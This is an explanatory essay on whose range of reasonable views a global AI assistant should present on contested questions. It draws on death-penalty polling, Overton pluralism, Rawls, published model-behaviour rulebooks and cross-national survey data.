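# Whose range of reasonable opinion a global AI assistant should use

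## What a reasonable range of views is and why it differs between countries

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions in ordinary language. Many of the questions people ask them have no agreed answer: whether abortion should be legal, how many immigrants a country should admit, how a state should punish murder. Assistants are commonly meant to set out the reasonable views on such a question and let the user judge. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and people in different countries would choose different ones. The death penalty is a convenient first example because recent laws and polls can be compared.

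### The death penalty in the United States, Japan and France

Twenty-seven US states keep the death penalty and 23 have abolished it, though executive orders have suspended it in four of the 27, according to *Americanii s-au răzgândit după jumătate de secol*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax that draws on the Death Penalty Information Center, a US research group. The center's *Public Opinion* reports that a Gallup poll in October 2026 found 49% of adults in favor and 45% against, the first time support had fallen below half since 1971. Three months earlier, a Pew Research Center survey had found 66% in favor and 32% opposed (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026, *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*). Much of that gap probably comes from the method. Gallup polls by telephone and Pew now polls mostly online, and when Pew ran both kinds of survey side by side in 2019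 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points higher online. On either figure, the death penalty is still a live debate in the US, with tens of millions of adults on each side.

Japan hanged a man on August 21, 2026 for an arson attack that killed five people, and 100 prisoners remain on its death row, according to CBS News' *Japan hangs man convicted of killing 5 people in pachinko parlor fire*. The government surveys opinion on the death penalty every five years. Nippon.com's *Survey Finds Strong Public Support for Capital Punishment in Japan* reports that in autumn 2024, 83.1% of respondents called the death penalty unavoidable and 16.5% wanted to abolish it. But 34.4% of those who answered "unavoidable" would accept abolition in future if circumstances change (Death Penalty News, 2025). Together, these two groups make up about 45% of respondents who are open to abolition now or later. Japan's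 largest lawyers' association has called the use of the survey misleading.

France abolished the death penalty in 1981, but the issue has kept resurfacing in public debate, as AgoraVox's *Peine de mort* (2026) notes. In June 2026, days after the death of a young girl shocked the country, the polling institute CSA (2026) asked people whether they were for or against a referendum on restoring the penalty for crimes against children; 68% were for and 32% against. Support ranged from 54% among people aged 65 and over to 90% among those aged 18 to 24, according to CNEWS's *Sondage : 68% des Français souhaitent un référendum* (2026). Respondents could want a referendum without wanting executions, and the girl's recent death may have affected their answers. Still, about half of respondents in an older poll reported by The Connexion favored bringing the penalty back.

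A politician who proposes to execute murderers holds an ordinary position in Tokyo or Texas, while in Paris the same proposal would overturn a law that has stood for 45 years. Among the Group of Seven rich democracies, only Japan and the United States still carry out executions. French public opinion remains unsettled, though, so restoring the death penalty would count as a fringe idea if judged by French law but not if judged by polls.

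The US Supreme Court has faced a version of this difficulty in deciding whether a punishment is cruel and unusual, which depends on whether it fits society's "evolving standards of decency". The Death Penalty Information Center explains that the Court has been reluctant to measure those standards by polls because results vary so much with the polling firm and the wording. The Court has looked instead at what state legislatures, juries, prosecutors and governors do.

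### The terms

A *contested question*, such as whether to allow the death penalty, is one on which informed people disagree because of values, interests or unsettled evidence. The *reasonable range* is the set of positions on such a question that an answer should present as open to serious debate. A designer setting the range normally has in mind a group of people whose opinions decide what falls inside it. This *reference population* could be the adults of one country, the adults of the world, a country's legislators, or experts. The *default answer* is what the assistant says when the user has given no instruction about viewpoint or country. Most of the difficulty is in deciding the default answer, because a user who asks for the French case against the death penalty has already chosen a viewpoint and a country.

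The idea of a reasonable range of views draws on an older idea from politics, now known as the *Overton window*. Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, an American think tank, proposed that an idea's political prospects depend mainly on whether it falls within the range that the public finds acceptable at the time. A politician can recommend anything inside that range without seeming too extreme to hold office. The range moves as norms change. Overton meant it as a description of what politicians can safely support, not as a test of whether a policy is wise.

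Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, applied the idea to language models, the AI systems behind assistants. They define the window *W(x)* as the set of all reasonable answers to a question *x*. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in *W(x)*, and a single text can do this by combining them. To find the window, they suggest surveying a population, grouping the replies into distinct answers, then polling again on which of those answers are reasonable and dropping any whose support falls below an *inclusion threshold*. They don't set the threshold, though it can determine which answers are included. Applied to the Japanese survey, a threshold of 15% keeps abolition in the range and a threshold of 20% removes it.

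Overton pluralism is one of three kinds of pluralism in their paper, and the other two ask different things of a model:

- *Overton pluralism*: asked whether murderers should face execution, the model sets out the case for keeping the penalty, the case for abolishing it, and any reasonable position in between.
- *Steerable pluralism*: told to answer from the standpoint of Catholic teaching, the model gives the Church's case for abolition faithfully.
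- *Distributional pluralism*: asked the Japanese survey question many times over, with Japanese adults as the population to match, the model replies "unavoidable" about 83 times in 100.

Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it would serve ordinary users badly, because each user sees one reply and most would never see the minority view. Steerable pluralism works only once somebody has named a perspective. Overton pluralism is the natural candidate for a default answer to a contested question, but it also has the greatest need for a definition of "reasonable".

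### Two meanings of "reasonable"

Sorensen and colleagues define a reasonable answer as one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". Later work often combines these criteria, although the first concerns good reasons and the second concerns how many people agree. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the goal as surfacing "multiple defensible perspectives within the socially acceptable window". *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains "rational breadth" as coverage of socially acceptable viewpoints.

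A view can be popular but poorly supported by evidence. In the Pew survey, 39% of American adults, and 55% of Republicans, said that the death penalty deters serious crime. Mediafax notes that decades of academic research have cast doubt on that claim. An assistant that judged views by how many people hold them would present deterrence as one reasonable view among others, while one that judged views by the reasons for them would report that many people believe in deterrence and then say what the research has found. The wider case for the death penalty stays within the range under either test, because at least 27% of American adults favor the penalty without saying that it deters, and 68% call it morally justified for a crime like murder.

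The reverse also happens. Abolition had the support of only 9% of respondents in Japan's previous survey, five years before the latest one. A 10% threshold would have struck it from a Japanese range, along with the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. In 2024 a Japanese court acquitted Iwao Hakamada, who had spent longer on death row than any other prisoner in the world. The argument was a serious one before that acquittal, whatever share of the public accepted it. (The rise from 9% to 16.5% is itself hard to read, because the government switched from interviews to mailed forms.)

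Whether the range of reasonable views should differ between countries depends largely on what a designer means by "reasonable". If it means widely held, the range depends on which population is used as the reference, and the Japanese and French ranges may properly differ. If it means defensible by good reasons, the range should be much the same everywhere, since an argument is equally strong in any country. Local facts can still matter, such as how often a country's courts convict the wrong person or what other sentences they can impose.

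Both meanings have drawbacks. Judging views by how many people hold them lets in popular mistakes and shuts out good arguments that few people accept. Judging them by their reasons depends on who does the judging, and that person's sense of a good reason comes partly from a particular country and profession. Sorensen and colleagues see a danger of false balance if the window is badly drawn, and suggest giving the level of support or certainty for each view alongside its content. This helps with both meanings, provided the answer distinguishes popularity ("most Japanese adults hold this") from evidence ("the evidence favors this").

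### Hallin's three spheres

Journalists drew boundaries of this kind long before AI developers did. In *The Uncensored War* (1986), a book on American coverage of the Vietnam War, the historian of journalism Daniel Hallin divided public discussion into three spheres. In the sphere of *consensus*, journalists assume that everyone agrees and feel free to take sides. In the sphere of *legitimate controversy*, they stay neutral and report the competing views. In the sphere of *deviance*, they ignore views or treat them as ridiculous or dangerous. The US Fairness Doctrine, for example, called on radio stations to balance left and right but specified that they need not give time to Communists, so a station could follow the rule perfectly and still convey a very American idea of balance.

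An assistant sorts topics in much the same way. It states some things as fact, gives both sides of others, and does not present certain positions as options. But the same topic can belong to different spheres in different countries.

The death penalty is a matter of legitimate controversy in the United States. In Japan, keeping it has been close to consensus within government, and the experience of justice ministers suggests how hard it is to dissent. Nippon.com's *Hanging of Osaka Arsonist is Japan’s First Execution Under Takaichi Government* describes three cases. Sugiura Seiken declared on taking office in 2005 that he would not sign execution orders, then retracted the statement amid criticism. Eda Satsuki called capital punishment "a flawed penalty" in 2011 and retracted that too. Chiba Keiko, who opposed the penalty, signed two orders in 2010, watched the executions and opened the execution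 chamber to the media, hoping to start a national debate.

In France, by contrast, support for the death penalty has been the position under pressure. Marine Le Pen, the leading far-right politician, raised the idea of a referendum on it in her 2012 campaign but left its return out of her official programme in 2017 and in her next campaign, according to The Connexion. In June 2026 another politician, Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, called for a national debate on restoring it for certain crimes against children. In Hallin's terms, he was trying to move the topic back into legitimate controversy.

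These placements are rough because Hallin was describing how journalists behave, and party programmes and ministers' retractions are indirect evidence of which sphere a country's press puts a topic in. His scheme also assumed that most news outlets addressed most of the public. Where the audience has split up, different groups within one country put the same topic in different spheres.

### Where a model's default range comes from

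A model has a default range of views whether or not anyone chooses one. The first source of that range is the training text. A language model learns by predicting the next words in an enormous body of writing, so it learns to give each answer to a question roughly as often as the writers did. At this stage the reference population is, in effect, whoever wrote the text. For the models that Sorensen and colleagues discuss, these were largely people writing in English in the United States.

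Next, in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce replies that the second would rate highly. The method fits an average preference, so it treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) points out that because the method usually pools many people's preferences, it may build in a single consensus set of values.

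Sorensen and colleagues tested how this stage affects the spread of opinion in models' answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions from international surveys before and after tuning, and measured how far the answers were from those of people in Japan, the United States and Germany. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for Japan, from 0.36 to 0.52 for the United States and from 0.35 to 0.51 for Germany. All five base models matched each country better than their tuned versions did. The distance between the American and Japanese publics was 0.26, so the tuned Gemma was further from either public than the two were from each other.

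Gemma moved away from all three countries by about the same amount, so these results don't prove that tuning makes a model more American. The tuned models did concentrate their answers on fewer options. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and a multiple-choice test does not show what a model would write in a full reply. In full replies, ratings could either narrow or widen the range of views. Raters tend to like confident answers, which favors a single view, but *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work that longer replies typically include a few perspectives anyway.

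The third source is the written rules developers give a model for handling contested questions. These rules are the most deliberate of the three sources, but the text and the ratings have already shaped the model's habits by the time developers apply them.

Editors at a national newspaper have a feel for what their readers take for granted, but an assistant with more than a billion users in many languages has no home audience. A question in French may come from Paris, Montreal or Dakar. Suppose a user asks whether the death penalty is right and gives no other context. An even-handed reply suits an American reader but presents a French reader with the reversal of their country's 45-year-old abolition law as an ordinary option. A reply that treats abolition as settled excludes the view of four in five Japanese respondents from serious debate. Declining to answer would mark the question as too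 sensitive to discuss, which few Americans would accept. The developer has to choose one of these replies, or write a better one, before knowing who will read it.

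## Choosing whose range of views counts

A designer can take the range of reasonable views from at least four populations: people in the user's country, speakers of the language in which the user asks, people worldwide, or people in the developer's country. Alternatively, the designer can disregard how many people hold a position and accept it only if good reasons and evidence support it and it respects basic rights. Each of these five standards has advantages, and each fails badly in some cases.

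### The case for each standard and the main objection

The best reason to use the range of opinion in the user's own country is that people mostly argue about laws they live under and can vote to change. A French user following the debate over a death penalty referendum needs to know what other French people think, and might fairly resent an answer based on what Texans think. The strongest objection is that a national majority then decides what everyone in the country gets to hear. Members of an unpopular minority would find their case missing where they most need it made. Using the user's country also works poorly when someone in Canada asks about Japan, because Canadian opinion is then irrelevant.

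The assistant always knows the language of a query, so using it to choose a range of views requires no location data. People who share a language also often share newspapers, television and a political vocabulary. But they may live under very different laws and have no politics in common. English is an extreme case, since many people who write to an assistant in English live in countries where few people speak it as a first language.

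Counting everyone in the world equally suits a product that people use almost everywhere, and no user can complain that a foreigner's opinion counted more than their own. But India and China together have more than a third of the world's people, and the opinions of a small country barely affect the total.

When nobody chooses a standard, an assistant often uses the range of opinion in its developer's own country, because the training text and the people who rate replies may lean toward that country's views. A developer could also reasonably choose that range on purpose. Its staff know the country's politics well enough to notice mistakes, the country's courts and press can hold the company to account, and users who dislike an American range can try a Chinese or French assistant. The objection is that users elsewhere never agreed to the standard and usually can't see it. Americans who would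 object to a Chinese company applying Chinese public opinion worldwide should expect Brazilians to object if an American company does the same with American opinion.

A standard of reasons, evidence and rights protects people whose views a head count can leave out, such as Japan's opponents of the death penalty. Its weakness is that somebody has to apply it, and in practice that person works for the developer. The Model Spec is the public rulebook for how models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to it, and staff from across the company approve the final version. They may judge well, but they are a kind of reference population, far smaller than any country's.

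### How pooling two countries changes the answer

Suppose that 70% of people in a country of 10 million hold a view, and 3% of people in a country of 300 million hold it too. That is 7 million people in the small country and 9 million in the large one, or about 5.2% of their combined population. Whether an answer has to include the view depends on which population is counted and what share of it must hold a view for that view to be included.

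| Whose opinions count | Share holding the view | 5% threshold | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small country | 70% | Include | Include |
| Large country | 3% | May leave out | May leave out |
| Both, each person counting equally | 5.2% | Include | May leave out |
| Both, each country counting equally | 36.5% | Include | Include |
| Nobody's (reasons, evidence and rights) | Not relevant | Depends on the argument | Depends on the argument |

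A designer who goes by opinion in the user's country would show the view to users in the small country and could omit it for users in the large one, whether the threshold is 5% or 10%. If the developer is based in the large country and goes by opinion there, the assistant could omit the view for everyone. If the designer pools the two populations, because they share a language or because they stand in for the whole world, the assistant would include the view at the 5% threshold but could omit it at 10%. At 10%, people in the small country could then get an answer that leaves out what seven in ten of them believe.

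Even if all 10 million people in the small country held the view, the pooled share would be only 6.1%. For the pooled share to reach 10% without any change in the small country, support in the large one would have to rise from 3% to 8%.

The effect is much stronger worldwide. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so a 5% threshold requires about 415 million supporters. Only India and China have that many inhabitants, so a view confined to any other single country could not qualify even if everyone there held it.

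Counting each country equally would keep large countries from outweighing small ones, but it would give an Icelander more than 3,000 times the weight of an Indian. Another option is to include any view that passes the threshold in at least one country. This would include the majority view in every country, but it would also make some answers very long and let in mistaken views that are popular in any one country.

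### Five hard cases

The table applies the five standards to cases that raise problems other than population size: a majority that rejects equal rights for a minority, a state that punishes dissent, an emigrant, a language that is official in twenty countries, and a user whose location is unknown.

| Standard | Hostile majority | Punished dissent | Emigrant | Shared language | Unknown location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
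| User's country | Minority's case may drop out | Range shrinks to what people dare to say | Residence and origin may conflict | No difficulty if the country is known | Gives no answer |
| Query language | Same risk, but smaller if several countries share the language | Speakers abroad widen the range | Points to the country of origin if the emigrant still uses its language | Largest country dominates | Works |
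| Whole world | Minority's case usually stays in | Little effect unless the state is very large | No effect | No effect | Works |
| Developer's country | Depends on opinion there | Little effect unless it is the state in question | No effect | No effect | Works, but the range may be foreign to the user |
| Reasons, evidence and rights | Minority's case stays in | Dissenters' arguments count in full | No effect | No effect | Works |

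Nigeria is an example of a hostile majority. In 2019, Pew found that 7% of Nigerians thought society should accept homosexuality. If Nigeria is the reference population, a 5% threshold keeps that position in the answer, but a 10% threshold excludes it, and a gay user in Lagos could then read an answer that treats the question of his rights as settled. Counting opinion worldwide would easily keep the position in. A designer who used a standard of rights would also have to decide whether to treat the majority's position as reasonable or only as a fact about what most Nigerians believe.

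Where a state punishes dissent, a poll partly measures what people dare to tell a stranger. The economist Timur Kuran called this misreporting of views *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A designer who relies on such polls passes the government's censorship on to the user. Counting the views of everyone who speaks a language, rather than everyone in a country, helps somewhat, because Russian speakers in Berlin can say things that those in Moscow can't. However, people who leave a country are not a fair sample of those who stay.

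If a Japanese citizen living in Paris asks in Japanese about the death penalty, the assistant could use the French range of opinion because of where she lives, or the Japanese range because of her language. The assistant can't tell whether she still votes in Japan and takes no interest in French politics, or left Japan partly to get away from opinion there.

Spanish is an official language in twenty countries. Argentina legalized abortion in 2020, while El Salvador has banned it without exception since 1998. If every Spanish speaker counts equally, the range of views leans toward Mexico's, where about a quarter of them live, and may fit neither Argentina nor El Salvador.

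World opinion, the developer's country and the standard of reasons all work easily for emigrants and users in unknown locations, but only because each gives every user the same range. A designer who prefers the user's country still needs one of these three as a fallback when the assistant doesn't know that country.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

Designers who don't want to set the range of reasonable opinion by how many people hold each view can draw heavily on the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls distinguished the fact that people hold many views, some because of prejudice or self-interest, from what he called *reasonable pluralism*, the variety of religions and moral outlooks that people reach by reasoning carefully and in good faith. He expected this variety to last as long as people were free. He attributed it to the "burdens of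 judgment": evidence is complex, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently and have different life experiences. A reasonable person accepts this, offers others fair terms of cooperation, and does not use the state to suppress other reasonable beliefs.

The resulting range includes some views that few people hold and excludes some that many people hold. It includes a tiny religious community's case against euthanasia, but excludes a proposal to take the vote away from an ethnic minority, even if 80% of people support it, because the proposal doesn't offer that minority fair terms. Rawls was writing about what can justify laws in a liberal democracy, not about what people may read, so a designer who uses his test is adapting it. An answer can describe a position accurately while treating it as outside the reasonable range.

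In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls took a more permissive view of relations between societies. He argued that liberal peoples should treat non-liberal peoples as equals if they are "decent". A decent people does not wage aggressive war, secures a short list of human rights, and consults the groups that make up its society, letting them dissent and giving them a serious reply. The list covers life, freedom from slavery, some liberty of conscience, personal property and treating like cases alike, but leaves out equal political rights and full freedom of speech. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims but lets followers of other religions worship without fear.

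A designer who follows Rawls therefore still has to choose between the range of proposals that are reasonable in a liberal democracy and the wider range that liberal peoples should tolerate in other societies. Reserving high office for one religion, as Rawls's imagined country Kazanistan does, falls only within the wider range, and punishing all dissent falls outside both.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum criticized this difference in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006). Inside a liberal state, a religious group may preach that women should obey men, but it may not deny them equal citizenship. If the same group has its own country, Rawls's theory allows it to deny women equal political rights and remain in good standing. The rights a woman can claim then depend on where the border was drawn. Nussbaum held that every person has the same basic entitlements, but thought outsiders should generally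 use persuasion rather than force to get other states to honor them.

Her objection is particularly strong for an assistant. Rawls's tolerance is attractive largely because it restrains sanctions and intervention, and answering a question is neither. Rawls also left liberal citizens free to criticize decent peoples. But no single critic talks to a billion people, as a global assistant might. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives a reason for restraint, writing that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

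Designers can reduce much of the difficulty by separating two uses of a reference population, which are deciding which positions an answer presents as open to debate and describing how popular each position is. Head counts are suitable for describing popularity, as long as the answer names the population. Reasons and rights are a better basis for deciding what is open to debate, because head counts can leave out both the Nigerian minority and the small country's majority simply because of how people are counted. Even so, an answer should at least report a view that most people in some relevant country hold, since users may have to live with its consequences whatever its merits.

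### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

The Model Spec of October 27, 2025 has a rule headed "Assume an objective point of view". On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give the relevant context, including laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives", without taking a stance. When there are several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones, make the strongest argument for each, and divide its attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support".

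OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts, so an assistant could follow the rule and still give different answers. For a user in the Netherlands, where euthanasia has been legal since 2002 and has broad support, an assistant that went by acceptance in the user's country would give most of the space to the case for legal euthanasia. If it went by acceptance worldwide, it might give that case much less.

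Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, as with the popular belief that the death penalty deters murder. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* (2024), a commentary on an earlier version, objected that popular opinion seemed to determine both how much attention a view gets and what counts as true, and urged OpenAI to keep facts and values apart. The 2025 text partly does so, since on factual questions the model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) also list an August 2026 clarification on handling false or unsupported premises. Acceptance therefore matters mainly for questions of value, which are the hardest to settle with evidence and the ones countries disagree about most.

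OpenAI's examples hint at the population its staff had in mind. One example treats the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, as one of the "less mainstream" traditions and institutions that the model should present respectfully and in context. Jirgas are mainstream for many of the people who use them. In another example, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. The model doesn't ask which country's policy the user means in either of the approved replies, though an Indian user might well be thinking of caste quotas.

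The rule has an exception for violations of fundamental human rights. If a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, the model should state clearly that these are wrong. Hardly anyone now defends either in public, so the examples don't help with harder cases, such as the death penalty. France banned it in its constitution in 2007, and nearly all members of the Council of Europe have ratified a treaty that bans it in all circumstances. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has members all over the world, allows countries that keep the death penalty to use it for the most serious crimes. The model should call executions wrong if it follows European law, but present both sides if it follows the covenant.

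OpenAI takes a firmer position on states that punish dissent. In a separate guideline, "No topic is off limits", it treats refusing to discuss a polarizing subject as a form of agenda. Its approved reply about Tiananmen Square describes the protests and massacre of 1989, then adds that China heavily censors discussion of them. The reply is not limited to what people in China can safely say, although OpenAI separately provides for compliance with local law.

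OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version of the spec on October 29, 2026, and regrouped its rules around five values. Objectivity remains the default, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the model can take a side when a user asks it to. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should not infer a preferred viewpoint from what it thinks the person wants to hear. In an example described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have called themselves committed Democrats still get both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court ruling unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

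This counts against tailoring the range to the user's country without being asked. If a user's declared political allegiance should not tilt the answer, a guess about their nationality is an even weaker reason to tilt it. But OpenAI also wants style to vary with language and culture, and it has added guidance on following relevant social norms. A model could easily mistake a local taboo for such a norm. The changelog additions that Infobae lists don't address whose acceptance counts, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

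OpenAI does not expect its rules to please everyone. Joanne Jang, of its model behavior team, said in 2025 that no one set of behavior standards would be loved all over the world, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reports. OpenAI has tried to find out how far the public agrees with its rules. Its early pilot studies involved about 1,000 people, who OpenAI said did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Later, it had a model rank answers according to the Spec and found that the rankings largely matched people's views. It cautioned that the Spec is "inherently underspecified", so another model might rank the answers differently, and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. Some of the agreement may come from that training.

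### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and generally favors cultivating judgment over writing strict procedures. It describes good values as real care for others combined with the practical wisdom to apply it, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". On contested political and moral topics, Claude is meant by default to give balanced information in neutral terms and not to volunteer opinions. This reticence applies to questions on which the evidence or moral opinion is divided, and it should not blur plain facts. Anthropic also wants people from many traditions to have reason to welcome Claude, and wants Claude to avoid flattening the world's diversity.

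Whether an answer is welcome to people of many traditions is a different test from how many people agree with it. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept an answer on euthanasia that neither would have written. The test is harder to apply where a majority will accept only an answer that denies a minority's equality, because no answer will then be welcome to both groups. Askell and colleagues also don't name a population whose disagreement makes a topic contested. They acknowledge that judgment is less predictable and transparent than rules, and harder to evaluate. A user in Lagos or Paris can't look up whose disagreements count, and can only try to work it out by comparing Claude's answers.

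## Comparing opinion across countries, and models with each country

Once a designer has chosen a population, someone has to find out what its members think. Two long-running survey programs ask people in many countries the same questions. An academic network has run the World Values Survey since 1981, asking about religion, family, morals and politics. The network and its European partner interviewed more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions between 2017 and 2022, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Pew's surveys cover fewer countries but often come out sooner. For its latest comparison of moral views, Pew surveyed more than 30,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025, as Evans, Lesage and colleagues report in *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026).

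### Finding the questions on which countries differ

One way to find questions that divide countries is to rank them by how far the countries' average answers spread. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) used this ranking to help cut 353 World Values Survey questions to 55. A designer setting a range also needs the share of people who gave each answer, because an inclusion threshold applies to shares. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) gives those shares for nine behaviors, which people could call morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table shows the percentage who answered "unacceptable" for four of them.

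| | Sweden | US | Japan | India | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 5 | 39 | 21 | 59 | 93 | 96 |
| Abortion | 5 | 47 | 18 | 67 | 93 | 86 |
| Gambling | 32 | 29 | 40 | 83 | 89 | 72 |
| Contraceptives | 1 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 28 | 47 |

Homosexuality has the widest spread of the nine. Opinion can also differ widely between countries in the same region. In South Korea, 56% of people call homosexuality unacceptable, compared with 21% in Japan, and 71% of Italians object to gambling, compared with 40% of Spaniards. A designer who used a single range for East Asia or southern Europe would misjudge at least one country in that region.

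Pew Research Center's *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World* reports a 2024 survey of 35 countries that asked how much influence the sacred text of the country's main religion should have on national law. In nine Western countries, including France, Germany and Sweden, half or more said the Bible should have no influence. In the Philippines, 51% wanted it to have a great deal and 18% wanted little or none, according to *Should religion influence laws* (2025), a Philippine news report. Americans were divided, with 49% wanting at least a fair amount.

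On the same subject, the World Values Survey asks whether it is essential to democracy that religious authorities interpret the laws. In the World Values Survey (2024) data, 47.8% of Americans chose the lowest point on a ten-point scale, "not an essential characteristic". In the World Values Survey (2023) data, only 14.5% of Iraqis chose it, but no other point drew much more. Iraqis disagree with one another rather than sharing the opposite of the American view.

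The wording of a survey question can decide whether a position falls within the range of reasonable opinion. In 2019, 7% of Nigerians said society should accept homosexuality, which would pass a 5% threshold. In 2025, only 4% called homosexuality morally acceptable or not a moral issue, which would not. Opinion may not have changed, since the questions differ. Moral judgments also don't settle questions about law. For example, 90% of Americans call extramarital affairs wrong, but a designer can't infer from that how many of them want to make affairs a crime.

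### Four kinds of question

Some countries have settled the same question in opposite directions. Counting "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" together, 94% of Swedes have no moral objection to homosexuality, while 96% of Nigerians have one. A 10% threshold would then include only the first view in Sweden and only the second in Nigeria.

Other questions are contested in one country and settled in another. Americans split 52% to 47% over whether abortion is morally wrong, while Swedes split 92% to 5%. The designer's choice of countries to compare determines which questions fall into this group. Homosexuality is settled in both Sweden and Nigeria but contested in the United States, where opinion splits 60% to 39%.

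A third group is disputes between states, such as who has sovereignty over Taiwan, Kashmir or Western Sahara. The public on each side may be nearly unanimous, so the polls can look like those on homosexuality. But Sweden and Nigeria can each keep their own laws, while Taiwan can't both be and not be part of China. If an assistant took the range from the user's country, it would give users on each side their own government's claim. The people who live in the territory have the strongest case for being heard, but the sides may disagree about who those people are. The United Nations planned a referendum in Western Sahara for 1992 and never held it, largely because Morocco and the independence movement could not agree on who should vote.

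Finally, some questions are debated in only a few countries. Whether married couples must share a surname has divided Japanese politics for decades but hardly arises elsewhere. Pollsters in other countries rarely ask about such things, and if they did, people would answer anyway. In an American experiment that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. Most answers to a worldwide poll on a question like the surname rule would be opinions formed on the spot, so the designer has little choice but to look at the country that is having the debate.

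### Measuring how far two ranges overlap

Suppose that in country A 55% of people want to ban something, 35% want restrictions and 10% want no limits. In country B the shares are 4%, 30% and 66%. At a 10% threshold, A's range contains all three positions and B's contains two, restrictions and no limits. The overlap is the number of positions in both ranges divided by the number in either, here two out of three. Moving the threshold changes the result a good deal:

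| Threshold | Country A's range | Country B's range | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Ban, restrictions, no limits | Ban, restrictions, no limits | 3 of 3 |
| 10% | Ban, restrictions, no limits | Restrictions, no limits | 2 of 3 |
| 15% | Ban, restrictions | Restrictions, no limits | 1 of 3 |
| 50% | Ban | No limits | 0 of 2 |

The 10% result is also sensitive to sampling error. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a true share of 10% will usually measure between 8% and 12%. If the poll in country A found 9%, the overlap would drop to one in three even if nobody's opinion had changed. A designer can guard against this by keeping any position whose margin of error reaches the threshold.

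The same calculation works for Pew's abortion figures. With a 10% threshold and each answer counted separately, the American range contains all three answers ("acceptable", "not a moral issue" and "unacceptable"). The Swedish range contains "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", and the Nigerian range contains only "unacceptable". The United States therefore shares two of the three positions with Sweden and one with Nigeria, while Sweden and Nigeria share none.

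These results depend on which answers a pollster records and how the designer groups them. In Indonesia, 2% call homosexuality acceptable and 5% call it not a moral issue. Combined, they round to 6% and pass a 5% threshold, which "acceptable" alone would not. On abortion, 20% of Poles and 26% of Israelis volunteered that it depends on the situation. Pew Research Center did not include that answer in the United States or Australia, so a designer relying on these tables would miss this middle position in America, where many people surely hold it too.

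### Fear and other distortions in national figures

People may not tell an interviewer what they think. The World Values Survey instructs its national teams not to pressure respondents or encourage untruthful answers. It also has interviewers carry letters of permission from local authorities where needed. In some places a survey may be impossible without these letters, but they can hardly reassure someone who fears the authorities.

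Researchers can estimate how much people conceal with a *list experiment*. Half the respondents see, say, three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.5 and 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement, though hardly anyone has revealed their own answer. Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of their respondents expressed support for the Communist Party in reply to a direct question, but the list experiments put support at between 50% and 70%. On the direct figures, a 10% threshold would leave opposition to the Party out of a Chinese range. On the others, it would go in easily. (Whether a designer should go by opinion under censorship at all is a separate question.)

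List experiments are too imprecise to measure views held by small minorities. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment typically has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so it could not distinguish a view that 4% hold from one that 14% hold. This limitation matters for Nigeria, where gay sex is punished with prison and Pew's interviewers asked people about homosexuality face-to-face. The true share with no moral objection could well be above 4%.

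International surveys leave out many countries. Pew's 25-country survey does not cover China, Russia or any Arab country. The World Values Survey covers many more countries, but the data from its 2017–2022 round did not include India, the world's most populous country, until an update in April 2024. Some questions are also skipped in particular countries. Pew did not ask Indians about pornography, or Tunisians about the Quran's influence on law. Filling such a gap with a neighboring country's figures is risky, as the difference between Japan and South Korea suggests.

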